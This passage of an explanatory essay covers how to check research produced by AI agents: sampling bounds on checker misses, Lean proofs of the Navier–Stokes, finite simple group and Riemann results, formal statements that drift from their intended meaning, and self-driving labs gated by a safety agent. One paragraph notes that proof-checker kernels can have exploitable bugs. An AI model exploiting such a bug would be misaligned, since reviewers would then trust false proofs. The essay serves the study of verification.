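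A clean report is harder to trust, because it may mean only that the checker missed something. Queen and colleagues' audit agents, for example, were good at finding contradictions between a report and its trace, but a mistake repeated in both would have escaped them. People can still measure how often a checker misses faults by examining a random sample of the papers it passed. If they examine n papers and find no faults, the share of faulty papers among those it passed is probably below

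3 / n

with 95% confidence. A sample of 100 would put the limit at about 3%, whether the checker had passed 1,000 papers or 100,000. So the chain does end in human judgement, as Mo says, but the amount of judgement needn't grow with the number of papers. The limit applies only to faults that the people would recognise, and they would need a new sample whenever the checker or the kind of paper changed.

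## How fields differ in the speed of checking results

How long it takes to check a result depends on the field. A computer can confirm a very long mathematical proof within a day. It can often repeat a simulation as quickly, but repeating it doesn't show that it matches the real world. Even a fully automated laboratory test can be slower if it requires growing cells.

### What a proof checker confirms

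Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. The check is the same whether a mathematician or an unreliable agent wrote the proof.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid can do this if a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

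OpenAI's staff steered the agents during those 88 hours. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that this smoothness can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

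The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens of text, enough to fill more than a million books of 100,000 tokens each. Nobody could check that much text by reading it, but verifying the theorem only requires checking the final proof in Lean. Once Lean has accepted that proof, the agents' earlier mistakes and dead ends don't affect whether the theorem is true.

Agents can also use Lean to check older proofs written by people. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A cube has finite symmetry, for example, because it looks the same after any of 24 rotations. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines.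 The theorem held up, although they found problems in the articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were more serious departures from the published record that they had to resolve.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Lean checks a proof of the statement someone has written in code, which may not be the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a statement but won't accept any proof of it.

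That error would show up as soon as someone tried to prove the theorem. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof may succeed and nobody may notice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of its results came with Lean code. For about 38 of those results, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

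The statement can also be too long to check at a glance. The classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of most of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and he considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that they were right. The proof is reasonable evidence that the code didn't define the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, because the real group would then be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But it doesn't rule out a definition that accidentally let in extra groups, since that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

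A written proof can be wrong even when the formal theorem beside it is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and the code compiled, even though the original argument was wrong.

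Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The written proof bounds the derivatives of one function using derivatives of another that are up to four orders higher. The Lean version needs up to five orders, so it proves a slightly weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written estimate is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The difference would matter to a mathematician who wanted to reuse the written estimate, because Lean has not checked it.

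The kernel could also contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people discovered several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner, who wrote one of these checkers, has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

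### A proof that people don't yet understand

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed. It is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to x, written π(x), stays close to a standard estimate Li(x):

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

for some constant C and all x from 2 upwards. The generalized hypothesis extends this control to primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of both that he had found with Claude. It came as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports.

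The machine checks were quick. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement, and an independent checker had accepted the proof by 19:06. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the code proved the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Because that statement was already in the library, the certification largely settles whether the theorem is the intended one.

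Understanding the proof is much slower. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." On 24 November, three mathematicians proposed the GRH Polymath project, an open collaboration to find out why. According to Torres, its members want to coordinate checking and simplifying the proof, make it readable, work out how it relates to earlier papers, and explore its new ideas.

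Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used AI models to write a 265-page draft guide to the argument. But Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A longer edition, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, which is still 7,500 pages at 40 lines a page.

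Whether this delay matters depends on what someone wants from the theorem. Many published results assume the generalized hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that assumption. But someone who wants to apply the method to another problem has to know why it works. According to McBurnett, the mathematician Terence Tao has argued that the profession should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining and refining proofs.

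A proof written for people takes longer to verify than one a computer can check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, Torres reports, several people had used AI models to find apparent problems in it. AI made the search for errors much faster, but experts still had to decide whether each problem was real, because there was no Lean version for a computer to check.

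### Repeating a calculation

Most computational science has no equivalent of a completed proof. Suppose an engineer calculates the stress beside a hole in a steel plate and gets 300 megapascals, then gets the same result with a finer mesh. She has probably solved the equations correctly, but they assume that the steel springs back after any load. If this steel starts to deform permanently at 250 megapascals, the real stress will level off near that value and the plate will stretch out of shape. Rerunning the program will not reveal this, because every run makes the same assumption.

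Comparing a calculation with measurements can reveal a problem, but the time this takes varies widely. A forecaster can check tomorrow's predicted temperature within a day. A climate scientist can't wait to check a prediction about 2100, and has to test the model against past climates or test its parts separately. Agents can run and compare many more models, but they can't get these future measurements any sooner.

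Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, describe a study in which agents moved from a theorem to a calculation and then to an experiment. The agents worked with a diamond containing many tiny defects, each with a quantum property called spin that responds to microwave pulses. The defects all respond slightly differently, so researchers must make calibration measurements before they can predict how the whole group will react to a new sequence of pulses. The agents proved that for sequences of up to L pulses that differ only in phase (the timing of the wave), the number of calibration settings needed is exactly

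L² + 1

For three pulses this gives 10, while the bound in the original proposal was 91.

The proof assumes that each spin makes the same error on every pulse in a sequence. An agent used a supercomputer to test how much it would matter if this were false. In one test with six pulses, predictions stayed about as accurate as the measurement noise allowed, as long as hidden shifts between pulses were no larger than about 1.2 degrees. The agent backed this up with 252,620 exact bounds that anyone with the code could recompute. But the agents needed an experiment to find out whether the shifts in a real diamond were that small.

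### How a self-driving laboratory runs an experiment

Robots can't follow most protocols written for people. A chemist may read "warm gently until dissolved" and know what to do. A machine-readable version has to specify the vessel, the heater, the temperature, the stirring speed and the sensor reading that shows the solid has dissolved. It also has to include a step for when the solid hasn't dissolved after, say, 20 minutes. Bohrium's UniLabOS adds maps of where materials are and where they can move.

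The software then has to share the equipment among reactions. Suppose a reaction takes an hour and analysing the product takes ten minutes. One analyser can handle six reactions an hour, so a laboratory that goes from six reactors to twelve will get no more results unless it also buys a second analyser. The software also has to stagger the reactions so that finished samples don't spoil while waiting to be analysed.

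After each measurement, an algorithm chooses the next experiment. A common rule is to pick the conditions x with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x)

where μ(x) is the predicted result, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets how much the laboratory values exploring. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 80% at 70 degrees, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and 76% at 95 degrees, with an uncertainty of 8. If κ is 1, the scores are 82 and 84, so the laboratory tries 95 degrees. It may get a worse yield than at 70 degrees, but it will learn more.

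ChemOS 2.0, published in 2024 by a team led from the University of Toronto, connects these stages. It coordinates quantum-chemical calculations, laboratory instruments and the algorithm that picks the next experiment, much as an operating system coordinates a computer's programs. The team demonstrated it in a search for molecules for organic lasers. The calculations can rule out poor candidates before anyone spends time making them.

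Safety limits need to work even when the planning agent is wrong. Simulated trial runs, like those in UniLabOS, can catch collisions. In the diamond study, people capped voltage and power, and a separate safety agent had to approve each experiment. The team also simulated every new controller program before running it on the instrument. These limits can protect the equipment, but they don't screen out experiments that aren't worth doing.

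### The agents' experiment on diamond

Agents did much of the rejecting in the diamond study. Different agents served as proposer, principal investigator, computational researcher, experimentalist and manager. Over about 30 hours, the principal investigator rejected 75 research proposals. Of the first 56 fresh proposals, 52 repeated ideas it had already rejected. After the manager banned those ideas, the next nine proposals explored seven new directions.

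The principal investigator also rejected the first experimental design, which would have used calibration measurements to predict the diamond's response to four other pulse sequences. Ordinary interpolation, which estimates a value from its neighbours, could have predicted the same responses, so a correct prediction would not have supported the new theory. The agents then chose different calibrations, for which interpolation gave the wrong answer.

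The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria the agents had set in advance but failed two control checks. The signal had drifted up 7.6% over the morning, then jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone in the laboratory switched on the lights. The principal investigator ruled the run inconclusive. The experimentalist changed how the measurements alternated, tested the change in two short runs, and repeated the experiment for six hours without relaxing the criteria.

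This time the controls passed. The agents had combined the four responses into a single number, for which their theory predicted 39.7 ± 1.3 and interpolation predicted zero. The measured value was 40.0 ± 0.4. The result supports the theory for four sequences of three pulses in one diamond, but it doesn't test longer sequences. The decision to discard a run that had given the desired answer is at least as impressive as the result, given how often agents in other studies ignored contrary evidence.

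The agents worked within limits set by human researchers, who built the microscope and the microwave equipment, described them to the agents, configured the safety agent and wrote the instructions for each role. The researchers also list data analysis and drafting the manuscript among their contributions. This was a single project, so it doesn't show how often the same agents would produce a sound result. Mansouri and colleagues have released a version of the software, but not the prompts they used, and the data is available only on request.

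The experiment was also unusually well suited to agents. Each pulse sequence and its reading took about 52 millionths of a second, so six hours allowed roughly 400 million measurements, and nobody had to replenish supplies or tend cells. Research with living cells is seldom this fast or this free of manual work. The two main runs together took about 12 hours, less than half the time the agents had spent choosing a question.

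### Co-Scientist's biological hypotheses

In biology, an agent can produce a hypothesis much faster than it can be tested, although the literature may already contain part of the answer. Co-Scientist matched a finding by José Penadés's team on how superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind describes the finding as unpublished and known only inside the laboratory, and Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether his computer had been compromised.

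But Penadés's team had published an important part of the explanation in 2023. They reported in the title of a *Cell Host & Microbe* paper that a family of mobile genetic elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". (Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria.) Co-Scientist could therefore have started from the stolen tails and only needed to suggest that they let the elements enter different host species. That step is still useful, and the team had reached it too, but it is much less than a decade of work. The case therefore doesn't show that an agent can replace ten years of research with two days of computing.

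A similar objection applies to the drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for liver scarring. Two of them blocked scarring in liver cells and helped the cells regenerate, but Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to counter scarring. Still, finding better leads in the literature had some value, because the two drugs that Gary Peltz picked after reviewing it failed. Researchers must also still do the slowest tests, which check whether a drug works in patients and is safe at the necessary dose. Scarring can take months or years to change.

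### How much faster a whole project becomes

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that reading and computing take 40% of a research project and agents make them 100 times faster. The project then becomes

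1 / (0.6 + 0.4/100) ≈ 1.66

times faster. Infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 1.67, because the laboratory work would still take 60% of the original time. If reading and computing took 90% of the project, the same agents would make it 9.2 times faster. This is one reason why agents can speed up mathematics and computer science so much more than biology.

The sum changes if the laboratory runs experiments in parallel or needs fewer of them. Imagine a project of 100 days, with 40 days of reading and computing and 60 days in the laboratory. The laboratory work consists of 12 experiments on cells, each lasting five days. Agents cut the first part to 0.4 days. If the laboratory has to run n experiments and can run k at a time, the project takes

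0.4 + 5 × ⌈n/k⌉

days, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of batches.

| Laboratory work | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 experiments, one at a time | 60.4 days | 1.66 |
| 6 better-chosen experiments, one at a time | 30.4 days | 3.3 |
| 12 experiments, four at a time | 15.4 days | 6.5 |
| 6 better-chosen experiments, four at a time | 10.4 days | 9.6 |
| 12 experiments, all at once | 5.4 days | 18.5 |
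| 24 experiments, one at a time | 120.4 days | 0.83 |

Running experiments in parallel brings the largest gains here, but it requires more equipment, and the project still takes at least the five days that one experiment needs. It also works only if the experiments don't depend on each other's results. A laboratory that runs all 12 at once can't use the first result to improve the second experiment, and a contaminated batch of cells could ruin them all.

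Choosing better experiments needs no extra equipment. In the diamond study, rejecting the first design avoided a run that could not have distinguished the theory from interpolation. But agents can also lead a laboratory to choose worse. If easily generated ideas lead it to run 24 experiments instead of 12, one at a time, the project takes 120.4 days, compared with 100 days without agents.
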